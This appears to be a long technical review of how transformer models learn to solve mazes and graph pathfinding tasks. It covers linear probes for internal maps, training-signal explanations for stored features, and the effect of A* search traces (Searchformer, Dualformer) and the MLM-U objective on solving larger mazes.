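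In the third merge, the set that already includes (2,2) adds the cells reachable from there, including the target. Two merges would not be enough to connect (0,1) to the target by this method. In general, k merges cover 2ᵏ steps. If one layer pairs the cells and another makes the choice, a six-layer model has four layers left for merging. That is enough for 16 steps, but the longest possible path in a 5×5 maze has 24.

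The table leaves out routes that double back, which one-way edges rule out automatically. Maze connections work in both directions, so every cell in a connected maze can reach every other. The target is five steps from (0,1) and seven from (1,0), going back through (0,0). A set of all cells within four steps would therefore contain the target for neither exit, and a set of all cells within eight steps would contain it for both. To choose the right exit, a maze model would have to keep a separate set for each exit, as in the table, or also record distances.

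The causal mask is another obstacle, because the separator of an early connection in a maze transformer cannot merge with a connection listed after it. The model of Saparov and colleagues could attend to later tokens. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) predicts that a three-layer transformer can follow four-step chains only when the facts come in a suitable order, for instance when the third comes after the second and fourth. A trained model solved all three-step chains, but only 46.1% of four-step and 25.1% of five-step chains. Since the maze library shuffles the connections, merging at the separators would work for only some routes. The few positions after the list can attend to all the connections, so they would have to do the merging that the separators cannot.

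Theoretical results differ on how quickly the range grows with depth. Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer transformer that can check whether the goal lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, which gives 9 steps for six layers and 513 for twelve. Their construction requires attention without a causal mask. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), an L-layer model can handle graphs in which any two nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. No path in a 6×6 maze is longer than 35 steps, so jirpy's twelve layers are more than enough for a merging scheme. It is less certain that training would produce one. Saparov and colleagues found that training was less likely to succeed on larger graphs, and that larger models did no better. A model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could also look 13 or 14 steps ahead, but no further.

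### Distances between connections

The two-layer models of Cohen and colleagues seem to choose each step by distance, without building up a path. Their second-layer heads look up the edges at the current node and at the target. The vectors for these edges are arranged much like a standard mathematical embedding of the graph's edges.

That embedding starts from the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and links two of these nodes if their edges meet in the original graph. Its normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for linked edges i and j, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of links edge i has. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge a set of coordinates, and edges close together in the graph tend to have similar coordinates. At each step, the proposed algorithm compares the edges at the current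 node with those at the target, and follows whichever of the current node's edges is closest to any of the target's edges.

The algorithm, run without a neural network, found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. A single coordinate was enough for about 80% of graphs, but for the others the team increased the number, apparently until the algorithm succeeded. This makes the match less impressive, because a trained model isn't given the number of coordinates each graph needs. A prediction about the model's width is more persuasive. Graphs with ten nodes have up to 45 edges, so the team expected models with fewer than 45 entries in the residual stream to fail. The model with 32 entries did fail, and those with 64 or more learned the task.

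The maze models would be wide enough for this method, since jirpy's vectors have 256 entries and a maze has at most 35 connections. Acyclic mazes also avoid the graph models' hardest cases, in which several paths had nearly the same length. But the method needs each connection's vector to depend on the rest of the maze, because opening or closing a passage elsewhere changes the distances. After the first layer of Stan and Terry, the clearest features at a separator identify only the connection it ends, so a later layer would have to compute the distances. A researcher could look for them there, and run the algorithm on the same mazes to see whether it takes the same wrong turns as the model.

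## What training leads a model to build a map of the maze?

These models learn only to predict tokens, so something about the model, the mazes or the training must make a map useful. To see when a map forms, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained wall probes on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. In jirpy, probe accuracy and maze solving rose together and improved fastest during the same periods. Hallway, which learned only to follow corridors, never formed a clear map.

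Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the map helps jirpy solve mazes. Almost anything that improves with training will rise alongside accuracy. Matching jumps are stronger evidence than matching trends, but one underlying change could produce both jumps. For example, once the early layers learn to pair the two cells of each connection, the probes and the later layers both have better information to work with. The case for a causal role would be much stronger if training were repeated from different random starting weights and the map always improved just before the jump in accuracy, even though the jump came early in some runs and late in others.

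### The comparison with grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly starts to generalize. Earlier research had linked this sudden change to the formation of a structured representation that works for all inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues saw jirpy's accuracy on new mazes rise sharply as its map improved, and called the transition "grokking-like".

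The resemblance to grokking is only partial, because they describe a rapid improvement without a long delay before it. To show grokking in the strict sense, they would need a period in which jirpy solved its training mazes but failed on new ones. That would be surprising with 5 million training mazes, which are far harder to memorise than the small datasets on which grokking usually appears. Without such a period, the sharp rise shows that jirpy learned quickly at that point, but not that it switched from memorising to a general method.

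The taxi model offers a more detailed view of how such abilities develop. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller version on random walks through Manhattan and measured it at twelve checkpoints. Four of them show the order of events:

| Training updates | Legal moves represented correctly | Intersections reliably decoded | Rides without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
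| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% |

The model learned which moves were legal well before it could tell the intersections apart. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it first grouped intersections with the same legal moves and later learned to distinguish those within each group. It also learned the direction of the goal early. Most of the improvement in the rides came later, as the model got better at working out exactly where it was.

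This was a single run in which the model learned one fixed city, so a maze model might not follow the same order. But the result does show that parts of a map can develop at different times. Jirpy's checkpoint data cover only the accuracy of the wall probes and of the solutions, which is too coarse to reveal such parts.

### Good solvers without a decodable map

Some other models in the sweep, which varied in size and training length, solved mazes well even though the probes found no linear map in them. The team concluded on its poster that not all transformers form linear world models, "but the best ones do".

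A model can solve mazes well without a map that a linear probe can read at the path marker, but it may still have a map elsewhere. Stan and Terry store connections at the separators, where later positions can look them up, and a model that works this way has no obvious need to copy everything to the path marker. The hallway model may also have a map elsewhere, since its adjacency head attends to connected cells, which requires some information about connections to reach the last layer. The failure to find a map in hallway therefore applies only to linear probes at the path marker.

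The poster attributes the difference between the two models to their tasks, stating that training to follow paths does not lead to a map. This is plausible, because only a model at a fork needs to know what lies further along each branch. But the two models differ in several other ways that could matter:

- Jirpy is a much larger model.
- Jirpy's dataset was larger, and the study's list of settings gives six passes through it. If that is right, jirpy trained on ten times as many examples as hallway.
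- Hallway's mazes had shorter paths.
- Hallway trained on every token and jirpy only on the path. A corridor of 15 cells takes 56 tokens to list, while its path has at most 15 cells, so most of hallway's training went into predicting a list in random order.

Width and training time were also the only settings in the sweep that seemed to correlate with performance, though only weakly, and jirpy has more of both. To isolate the effect of forks, a researcher would have to train the same architecture on mazes with and without forks, using the same number of examples, similar path lengths and the same tokens counted in the loss. Stan and Terry don't provide this comparison, because both trained on the same mazes and Spies and colleagues analysed them only after training.

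### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 12 layers and 124 million parameters on 4×4 grids, keeping the architecture fixed and changing what the model learned to predict. Each sequence describes a walk, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where the two-letter codes name the cells. The names change between sequences, so the model can't memorise where a cell lies and has to work it out from the moves.

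The foraging model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The other two models learned to produce the shortest path between two cells after reading a walk through the grid. For the Hamiltonian model, this walk visited each of the 16 cells exactly once. The third model started as a copy of the Hamiltonian model and was trained further with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

| | Foraging | Hamiltonian | Retrained on random walks |
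|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict | next steps of a random walk | shortest path only | shortest path only |
| Needs past direction tokens | only in the earlier layers | in all layers | in all layers |
| Result on 5×5 grids | 98.3% of next steps | 3.6% of paths between opposite edges | 42.2% of paths on average, 78% between opposite edges |

In the foraging model, linear probes predicted a cell's row and column with an R² of 0.15 at layer 1 and about 0.93 at layer 8. (R² is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains, so 1 is perfect.) The directions for the two coordinates were almost exactly perpendicular. The shortest-path models had no such clear layout. The Hamiltonian model gave nearly the same representation to cells that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid, a shortcut that probably relied on the symmetry of its training walks.

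To test whether the foraging model relied on its coordinates, Baumgartner and colleagues gave it loops to complete, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the right answer is "aa". They set the vectors at all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to one layer, and left the last direction and the cell names intact. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onwards, so the later layers no longer needed those tokens.

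The answer to these loops is always the first cell, so a model that always guessed the first cell would have passed at every layer. The failures in the early layers rule that out. But the test shows only that information about the moves had left the direction tokens by layer 8. It doesn't show that the model had turned that information into coordinates. The evidence for coordinates comes from the probes, which are most accurate at the same layer.

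In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered gradually as the ablation moved to later layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models kept computing positions from the moves. However, they measured this on shortest paths, not loops, so part of the difference between the curves may come from the task.

The results on larger grids are not directly comparable either, because predicting one legal step is easier than producing a whole shortest path. A model could make a legal step every time by going back the way it came, and the foraging model was biased towards this after two or three steps, when its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to more than 96% beyond 30, by which point this bias had almost disappeared. This makes it more likely that the model had learned something general, but the 98.3% does not measure planning.

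The training also differed in batch size, the number of passes through the data, and the length of the input. The retrained model received random walks as input but still depended on direction tokens, so what a model has to predict may matter more than its input. But the extra training used a learning rate only a tenth as high, which may have been too low to replace a method that already worked.

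These grids have no internal walls, which is a more basic limitation for the maze question. The coordinates of two cells in them are enough to determine whether a step between the cells is possible. In a maze, coordinates show only which cells are adjacent, and a wall may still separate them.

### Why shortest paths produced a map in some models

Jirpy, Stan and Terry were all trained on shortest paths, so that kind of training does not prevent a model from building a map. The obvious difference from the grid and taxi models is that the maze models' input lists every connection. A maze model has to organise information it already has, while those models have to infer the layout from the moves.

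The choice of which tokens count in the loss does not by itself explain which models form a map. The loss counted only the path tokens for both jirpy and the shortest-path models of Baumgartner and colleagues, but only jirpy formed a clear map. It counted the whole sequence for both Hallway and the foraging model, but only the foraging model formed one.

The routes in the training data seem to matter a great deal when a model has to infer the layout. Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi models trained on random walks, shortest paths and noisy shortest paths, which are close to the shortest but vary. They counted an intersection as decoded if their method identified it correctly on at least 90% of visits. They decoded 99.6% of intersections in the model trained on random walks, compared with 12.7% for shortest paths and 17.1% for noisy shortest paths.

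The shortest-path model was smaller and had a much smaller dataset, so its score is hard to interpret. The noisy-path model is a better comparison because it was the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion. It still formed a far less accurate map. However, it made five passes through a smaller dataset, so its routes differed in variety as well as shape.

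Both models trained on shorter routes did learn the direction of the goal, with a typical error of 23 to 26 degrees, not much worse than the random-walk model's 18. This fits what they were trained to predict, since a direct route can usually be continued by heading towards the goal. A random walk reaches unlikely places in unlikely ways, and predicting which moves are legal there requires the taxi's exact location.

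The headline figures probably overstate the contrast. In a separate experiment with shortest-path training, a linear probe identified 92.3% of positions, while the method behind those figures, which compares average activations, identified only 53.9%. Some of the map that this method missed was evidently present in another form. But when Beckmann and colleagues used the probe's directions to change the encoded position, the next move changed accordingly in only 20.5% of cases, so the model seemed to make limited use of that information.

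Training on a variety of mazes may also help. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) reports that models trained on long inputs from many different mazes to predict the next observation implicitly learn a spatial map. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of memory states from 12 trips through four unfamiliar mazes, which is much weaker evidence than a probe or an intervention would provide.

### Storing what the next token does not need

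It is still puzzling that jirpy has a map at the path marker, where it does not need one to predict the next token. What it stores at the separators is similarly puzzling, because only path tokens counted toward its training loss, so storing information at the separators could not lower the loss at those positions.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can still produce such features. For any position and layer, they split the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's weights, into three parts:

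total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token at that position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that read the position through attention, and rewards it for preparing information they will use. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned in one place also runs in places where it has no use. (Training on several future tokens at once, as in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), changes the prediction task itself.)

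Rofin and colleagues measured the three parts in an Othello model by retraining it and recording how much each part pushed the weights towards the finished representation of the board. For squares that affected which moves were legal next, the direct part clearly helped (95% confidence interval 2.85 to 12.38 on their scale). For the other squares, the direct part had no clear effect (−4.69 to 2.74), but the pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) were still positive, and the model had also learned to represent these squares, though less accurately.

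They also tested what happens without pre-caching. In "myopic" training, the prediction error at one position cannot adjust the activations at another. Myopic models failed to learn a simple task that requires one layer to record the previous token and the next layer to use that record. Maze models face much the same problem when they pair two cells at a separator for later layers to look up. Pre-caching is therefore a good candidate to explain how the connection features arise, but no one appears to have run this test on a maze model.

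### Maps that cost little to make

A model may also keep information simply because keeping it is easy. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers with one or two layers learned to predict random walks that had to end at a given cell after 20 steps. The first attention layer averaged all moves so far with roughly equal weight. If right is (1,0) and up is (0,1), the walk right, right, up averages to (2/3, 1/3), which is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. A single averaging head can therefore provide coordinates with almost no extra computation.

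In one version of the task, obstacles left three cells with the same two possible moves and the same probabilities for each. The transformers represented these cells differently, even though predicting the next step did not require it. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a memory, predicted the walks just as well but did not separate the coordinates as cleanly. The form of the map therefore depended on the architecture as well as the task.

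In an acyclic maze, averaging the tokens in the adjacency list yields only the cell counts discussed earlier. This averaging could explain part of the accuracy of jirpy's wall probes, but not the connection features in Stan and Terry.

### A prediction made before training

A forum post on small transformers describes a mid-2026 test of a strict rule, that a model represents a feature only if it needs that feature to predict the next token. Its author published the predictions before training, so the rule could not be adjusted afterward to fit the results. The maze model had six layers and about 2 million parameters, and was trained on 100,000 mazes of 8×8 cells.

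Late in a path, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the rule implied that the starting cell should be missing from the activations. The author allowed a probe for the starting cell to score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The actual difference was 0.152, with scores of about 0.20 for the trained model and 0.05 for the untrained one. The author had also expected to find the distance through the maze in the activations, but did not.

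The author explains the starting cell by "carry-through", meaning that attention copies tokens forward from fixed places in the input whether or not the model needs them. In a later test on web server logs, this idea correctly predicted that the size of the first request in a session would remain decodable. The author also predicted that a running count of large responses would not be decodable, but it was. A count has to be computed from many tokens, so copying alone cannot explain it. The author gave carry-through only about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test.

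The maze result is weak evidence in either direction. The author measured how well the model predicted tokens but did not check whether its paths were legal, and a model that had not learned to solve mazes would have no reason to represent distance. The training data also averaged only 15 tokens per maze, whereas listing the connections of a full acyclic 8×8 maze takes 252. The model cannot have received such a list, so the test has little bearing on how a model builds a map from one. Even the positive finding could be explained by the sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe, because the starting cell is useful at the beginning of the path and the weights that look it up there also run at every later step.

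### How to separate the explanations

These accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different results if part of the training signal is removed. A researcher could train the same maze transformer normally, myopically, and myopically with separate weights for the adjacency list, counting only path tokens in the loss each time. In the last case, the list's weights would receive no training signal and would keep their random starting values, which would also provide the untrained control that the probing study lacked.

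The test would then be whether probes at the separators can tell which two cells are connected:

| Main reason the connections are stored | Normal | Myopic | Myopic, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later predictions need them | yes | no | no |
| Path positions share the same weights | yes | yes | no |
| Copying happens even without training | yes | yes | yes |

The probes should use pairs of mazes with identical cell counts, such as mazes A and B above. The researcher would also have to report how many mazes each model solves, because a myopic model may never learn the task.

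An experiment could test the role of the data by training some copies of the normal version on mazes with forks and others on mazes without them, matched for the number of connections and the length of the path. If forks create the need for a map, one should appear at the path marker only in the models trained on mazes with forks. If both groups form a map, hallway probably lacks one because of its size, its shorter training or the tokens it learned to predict.

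## What does a transformer learn from A* search traces?

The maze models described so far write only a path, so any search they perform has to happen in their activations. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers on sequences with a search trace, a written log of the steps of the A* search algorithm, between the maze and the path. These models solved far more large mazes than models trained on the same number of paths alone. Later experiments suggest that writing out the search is only part of the reason, because training on traces also helps a model that then writes the path directly.

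### How A* searches a maze

A* finds a shortest path by always exploring the most promising cell it has found so far. It keeps two sets of cells. The frontier contains cells that A* has found but not yet explored, and the closed set contains cells it has explored. For each cell n, it also stores two numbers:

- c(n), the length of the best route found so far from the start to n
- h(n), an estimate of the distance from n to the goal

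For mazes, Lehnert and colleagues estimate the distance as the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. This estimate ignores walls, so it can be too low but never too high. In each round, A* moves the frontier cell with the lowest c(n) + h(n) to the closed set. If that cell is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise A* adds each open neighbour to the frontier with a cost of c(n) + 1, unless it has already found a route to that neighbour that is at least as short.

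In the trace, a create line records that a cell has joined the frontier, and a close line records that it has moved to the closed set. Each line gives the cell's x and y coordinates, then its two costs, prefixed with "c" to distinguish them from coordinates. Lehnert and colleagues illustrate this with a 3×3 maze in which the path leads from (0,2) to (1,0). These coordinates give the column first, unlike those in the nine-cell maze used earlier.

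| Trace line | What happens | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start joins the frontier | (0,2) |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | A* explores the start | empty |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | The start's only open neighbour joins | (0,1) |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | A* explores (0,1) | empty |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | A new neighbour joins | (0,0) |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Another new neighbour joins | (0,0), (1,1) |
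| close 0 0 c2 c1 | A* breaks a tie and explores (0,0) | (1,1) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal joins | (1,1), (1,0) |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | A* breaks another tie, reaches the goal and stops | (1,1) |

The path follows in four lines: plan 0 2, plan 0 1, plan 0 0, plan 1 0. The cell (1,2) is also next to the start but never appears in the trace, so it must be blocked. A path through (1,1) would have been just as short. Lehnert and colleagues made one dataset in which A* breaks ties by a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one correct trace, and another in which it breaks them at random.

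In this small maze, c + h is 3 on every line because the estimate happens to be exact. A* has to search more cells when walls force a detour. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) shows a trace that its model wrote for a 15×15 maze. The estimate at the start is 10, but the path takes 16 steps. A* has to explore every reachable cell with c + h below 16 before it can rule out a shorter path, so the trace has 47 create lines for a path of 17 cells. Cell (5,13) appears in two of them, first with a cost of 9 and later with a cost of 7, after the search finds a shorter route to it.

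### An input that lists blocked cells

The input gives the start, the goal and every blocked cell, for example "wall 1 2". A wall in this format fills a whole cell. The 15×15 maze has 93 blocked cells, which take 279 tokens. In the 30×30 mazes, 30% to 50% of the cells are blocked, so the list takes about 800 to 1,350 tokens.

With an adjacency list, a model can look up which cells are connected to the current one. In this format, nothing in the input links a cell to its neighbours. Because x and y are separate tokens, the model has to combine them into a cell, work out the neighbours by adding or subtracting 1, and check each neighbour against the blocked cells. It can also infer much less from counting tokens than it could with an adjacency list, because the token 1 can stand for a column or a row.

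A cell missing from a list of blocked cells is open, whereas a pair of cells missing from an adjacency list has a wall between them. To treat a cell as open, the model has to check that no entry in the list of blocked cells matches it. This is awkward for an attention head because its weights always sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when nothing matches. One solution is to attend to a default token in that case.

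### What the model must look up to write one line

Take the line "create 1 0 c3 c0" from the small maze. To write it correctly, a model has to do the following:

1. Find the latest close line, which gives the cell being explored, (0,0), and its cost, 2.
2. Work out the neighbours inside the grid, (1,0) and (0,1).
3. Check that they are not blocked.
4. Check whether they already appear in the trace. The cell (0,1) does, with c + h = 3. Returning to it through (0,0) would give 5, so A* skips it.
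5. Add 1 to the cost of (0,0), which gives 3.
6. Find the goal in the input and compute the estimate, |1 − 1| + |0 − 0| = 0.

The model has to do most of this work before it writes the first coordinate. Writing "create" rather than "close" means that it will add another neighbour, and the next token, 1, determines which one. The costs are comparatively easy to work out.

The trace never lists the frontier. To write a close line, the model therefore has to search the whole trace for cells that have a create line but no close line yet, and pick the one with the lowest c + h. In 30×30 mazes, a model trained on complete traces wrote traces that averaged 1,538 tokens, or about 300 lines.

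Even after a complete trace, the model still has to work out the path. A* recovers the path by going back from the goal to its parent (the cell from which A* found it), then to that cell's parent, and so on to the start. The trace doesn't list the parents, although each create line follows its parent's close line. The model also has to write the path in the opposite direction, from start to goal, so at every fork it has to pick the branch that leads to the goal.

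The trace does make this choice easier, because it turns a maze that may contain loops into a tree in which each cell has one parent. Brinkmann and colleagues' model works backwards from the goal in such a tree, but it climbs only one step per layer, and the 30×30 mazes were chosen to have paths of at least 30 steps. A six-layer decoder would need a faster method, such as merging partial paths, and no one has shown which method these models use.

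### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues used an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder turns the maze into a set of vectors, and the decoder attends to them as it writes the trace and the path. The maze models had 15, 46 or 175 million parameters, with six to nine layers in both the encoder and the decoder. They trained "search-augmented" models on traces and paths, and "solution-only" models on paths alone.

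The table shows results for models trained on 100,000 mazes with fixed tie-breaking, as *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* later compiled them:

| | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million parameters, path only | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| 175 million parameters, path only | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 million parameters, trace and path | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |

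Making the path-only model more than ten times larger helped far less than adding traces. The comparison may even understate the benefit of traces, because on this dataset Lehnert and colleagues marked an answer wrong if any token of its trace differed from A*'s trace. Some of the answers marked wrong may still have ended with a correct path. If the traces have about 1,500 tokens and errors are independent, a score of 70.2% corresponds to roughly one wrong token in 4,000.

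For the mazes with random tie-breaking, Lehnert and colleagues sampled 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any answer contained a shortest path. Even the smallest search-augmented model did better than the largest solution-only model, especially with little training data. The solution-only models improved greatly with large enough training sets, which suggests that they can learn the task but need more examples.

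The name Searchformer strictly belongs to a later version that the team fine-tuned to write shorter traces for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The model generated 32 answers for each training puzzle, and the team kept the shortest one with an optimal solution if it was shorter than the original training sequence. They fine-tuned the model on these answers and repeated the procedure twice. The final model solved 93.7% of test puzzles optimally, compared with 90.8% before fine-tuning, and its traces were 26.8% shorter than those of A*. These figures are often quoted for Searchformer, but they apply to Sokoban, not mazes.

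Lehnert and colleagues argue that traces help because they allow extra computation. A search-augmented model can work through as many steps as the maze requires, while a solution-only model has to learn direct correlations between mazes and paths, many of which may be spurious.

### Dualformer and the effect of shortened traces

The experiments of Su and colleagues show that extra computation while writing cannot be the whole explanation. Their model, Dualformer, has the same architecture as the smallest maze model above, with 15 million parameters, and trained on 100,000 mazes of each size. Each time a maze came up in training, the program randomly chose how much of its trace to remove:

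| Share of examples | What the program removed |
|---|---|
| 45% | nothing |
| 16.7% | all close lines |
| 16.7% | all close lines and costs |
| 16.7% | all close lines and costs, and 30% of the create lines at random |
| 5% | the whole trace |

After training, the first token of the answer determines what the model writes. If the researchers supply "create", it writes a trace and then a path, and if they supply "plan", it writes the path straight away. Su and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of complete traces and bare paths. The results for 30×30 mazes give the share of mazes for which at least one of 64 answers contained a shortest path:

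| Training text | Writing the path directly | Writing a trace first | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 30.0% | – | – |
| Complete traces only | – | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |
| 95% complete traces, 5% paths only | 66.3% | 96.3% | 2,022 tokens |
| 90% complete traces, 10% paths only | 76.9% | 97.7% | 1,720 tokens |
| 60% complete traces, 40% paths only | 43.4% | 64.3% | 1,854 tokens |
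| Dualformer | 80.0% | 97.6% | 854 tokens |

Dualformer found a shortest path far more often than the model trained only on paths, even when neither wrote a trace. The two models were the same size and were trained on the same mazes, so Dualformer must have learned something from the traces that it could use without writing them out. Writing a trace raised its success rate by another 17.6 percentage points.

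Counting the best of 64 answers favours models that produce varied answers. Dualformer found about 18 different valid paths per maze, compared with about two for the path-only model. But Dualformer also did better on a score averaged over all answers, with 0.906 against the path-only model's 0.500. This score gives 1 to a shortest path, less to a longer one and 0 to an invalid one.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on shortening the traces. A model trained with the same 5% share of bare paths as Dualformer, but with complete traces in the other examples, reached 66.3% when it wrote the path directly. Shortening the traces raised this to 80.0% and cut the length of the traces the model wrote by more than half.

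Training on more bare paths eventually made the models worse at writing bare paths, plausibly because they overfit. They went through the 100,000 mazes about 64 times, which is enough repetition to start memorising paths, and predicting traces may discourage this. Su and colleagues also suspect that the path-only model memorises, because it almost always gives the same answer.

Dualformer still learned something narrower than A*, which works the same way at any wall density. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20×20 mazes with 30% to 50% of the cells blocked, then tested it on 50 mazes at each of several other densities as well. It found a shortest path in 97% to 100% of mazes within the training range and in 68% when 60% of the cells were blocked. With only 10% or 20% blocked, it solved no mazes, even with 64 attempts at each. Su and colleagues suspect that it failed because mazes with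 fewer walls have shorter inputs. If so, the failure would be the counterpart of Stan's on adjacency lists that were too long.

The same model did well on most rectangular mazes, finding a shortest path in every 20×10 maze and in 73% of the 20×16 ones. These results are hard to interpret because the input format has no token for grid size. If the inputs listed only blocked cells inside the smaller mazes, the area beyond the edge would have been encoded the same way as open cells.

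### Solving large mazes without traces

A different training objective can also produce good maze solvers, without any traces. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, December 2024) uses an objective called MLM-U, which hides a random part of the path and trains the model to fill it in. The share of hidden tokens varies uniformly between 0 and 100%:

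loss = −average of log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

The path from (1,0) to (2,0) in the nine-cell maze used earlier shows how this differs from next-token training:

(1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)

In next-token training, the model always sees the correct path up to the current cell, so it can predict most of a path by following corridors. It has to look ahead only at forks, where it may need to find the whole route at once. With MLM-U, the model may have to fill a single gap, such as the cell between (0,0) and (1,1), or all the cells between (0,0) and (2,1). Its training problems therefore range in difficulty from taking one step to finding the entire path.

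In the main experiment, Nolte and colleagues trained transformers with 8 million parameters on 100,000 acyclic mazes of each size, written in the adjacency-list format. A path counted as correct only if it matched the stored path exactly.

| | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| MLM-U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

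Both models write their answers one token at a time from left to right, so MLM-U has no advantage in how it generates the path. The next-token model was also large enough to learn its training mazes. On 10×10 mazes, it learned them faster than the MLM-U model did, but its accuracy on new mazes stopped improving at just under 50%. Training on 25,000 mazes was enough for the MLM-U model to solve new 10×10 mazes perfectly.

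Numerical precision mattered as well as the training objective. The 30×30 result was only 40% until the team stored the rotary position encodings in 32 bits instead of 16. At the lower precision, models tended to find the right general route but skipped or repeated cells. Next-token training also works better in other settings, such as the smaller mazes that Stan and Terry solve.

Nolte and colleagues then tested MLM-U on the mazes with blocked cells from Lehnert and colleagues. On 30×30 mazes, their 8-million-parameter model reached 85.5%, compared with 70.2% for the 175-million-parameter model trained with traces. This comparison is less fair than the first because exact matching is more demanding for a model that also has to write a trace. The MLM-U model also had 20 layers in each half instead of nine, and trained for up to 3,000 passes through the data instead of about 64. The result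 shows that traces are not necessary for solving these mazes, but it does not show that MLM-U is better than traces under equal conditions.

These results and Dualformer's point to a similar account of why traces help. Training on bare paths gives a model many easy predictions in corridors and a few very hard ones at forks. MLM-U adds predictions of intermediate difficulty, and a trace breaks the search into hundreds of small steps, each of which the model can learn from. A written trace also gives the model a place to store intermediate results, which would explain why Dualformer still does better with one. (The content of the trace may matter less than this account assumes, since *Beyond Semantics* (2025) attributes the benefit of intermediate tokens to something other than their apparent meaning.)

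### How attention heads could carry out a search

Theoretical work shows what individual heads would have to do to continue a written search. The simplest example is depth-first search, which backs up from dead ends just as the maze generator does. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a search from two heads. The model explores a hidden tree, seeing only the nodes it has visited and whether each one is a fork, a dead end or the goal.

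One head works as a memory by attending to earlier steps that left the current node and lowering the scores of the branches already tried. If the model has never left this node before, the head attends to a blank entry at the start. A head that checks for walls could use the same kind of default. The other head lowers the score for going back up at a fork and raises it at a dead end.

With invented strengths, the scores at a node with three branches could look like this:

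| Situation | Each tried branch | Each untried branch | Back up | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branch tried | – | 1 | −3 | any branch (33% each) |
| One tried | −29 | 1 | −3 | either remaining branch (49.5% each) |
| Two tried | −14 | 1 | −3 | the last branch (98%) |
| All three tried | −9 | – | −3 | back up (99%) |
| Dead end | – | −1 | 3 | back up (95%) |

The memory head splits a fixed penalty of 30 among the branches already tried. The penalty has to be large enough that, even when split three ways, it pushes every branch's score below the score for going back up. Neither head counts the branches or records that all of them have failed.

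Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce this mechanism when the only reward is for reaching the goal. A model trained on trees with one level of branches learns to return from dead ends and avoid repeating itself, but it doesn't reliably back up from a fork whose branches have all failed. With training on two-level trees, it learns to do that too and can then search deeper trees. The proof covers a simplified transformer that receives each step as a single vector. In a maze trace, each step takes several tokens, so earlier layers would have to combine them.

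Ma and Sojoudi's construction, whose range grows exponentially with model depth, also performs depth-first search. They prove that gradient-based training on written traces can reach it if the traces are suitably chosen. A deeper model can look further ahead at each step, so it could avoid some of the dead ends that a shallower model would have to write out.

Choosing the next cell in A* requires a comparison of the entire frontier, not just the branches at the current cell. The closest construction is in Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, for a search that always picks the unvisited node whose parent has the highest value. It takes three layers:

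1. The first layer marks each node in the trace as visited or merely found.
2. The second layer identifies the frontier and copies the parent's value to each node in it.
3. The third layer picks the node with the highest value.

For A*, the third layer would find the lowest c + h instead. The second layer could read each cell's costs from its create line, without looking up the parent. The number of layers stays the same however long the trace is, because attention can compare all the candidates at once.

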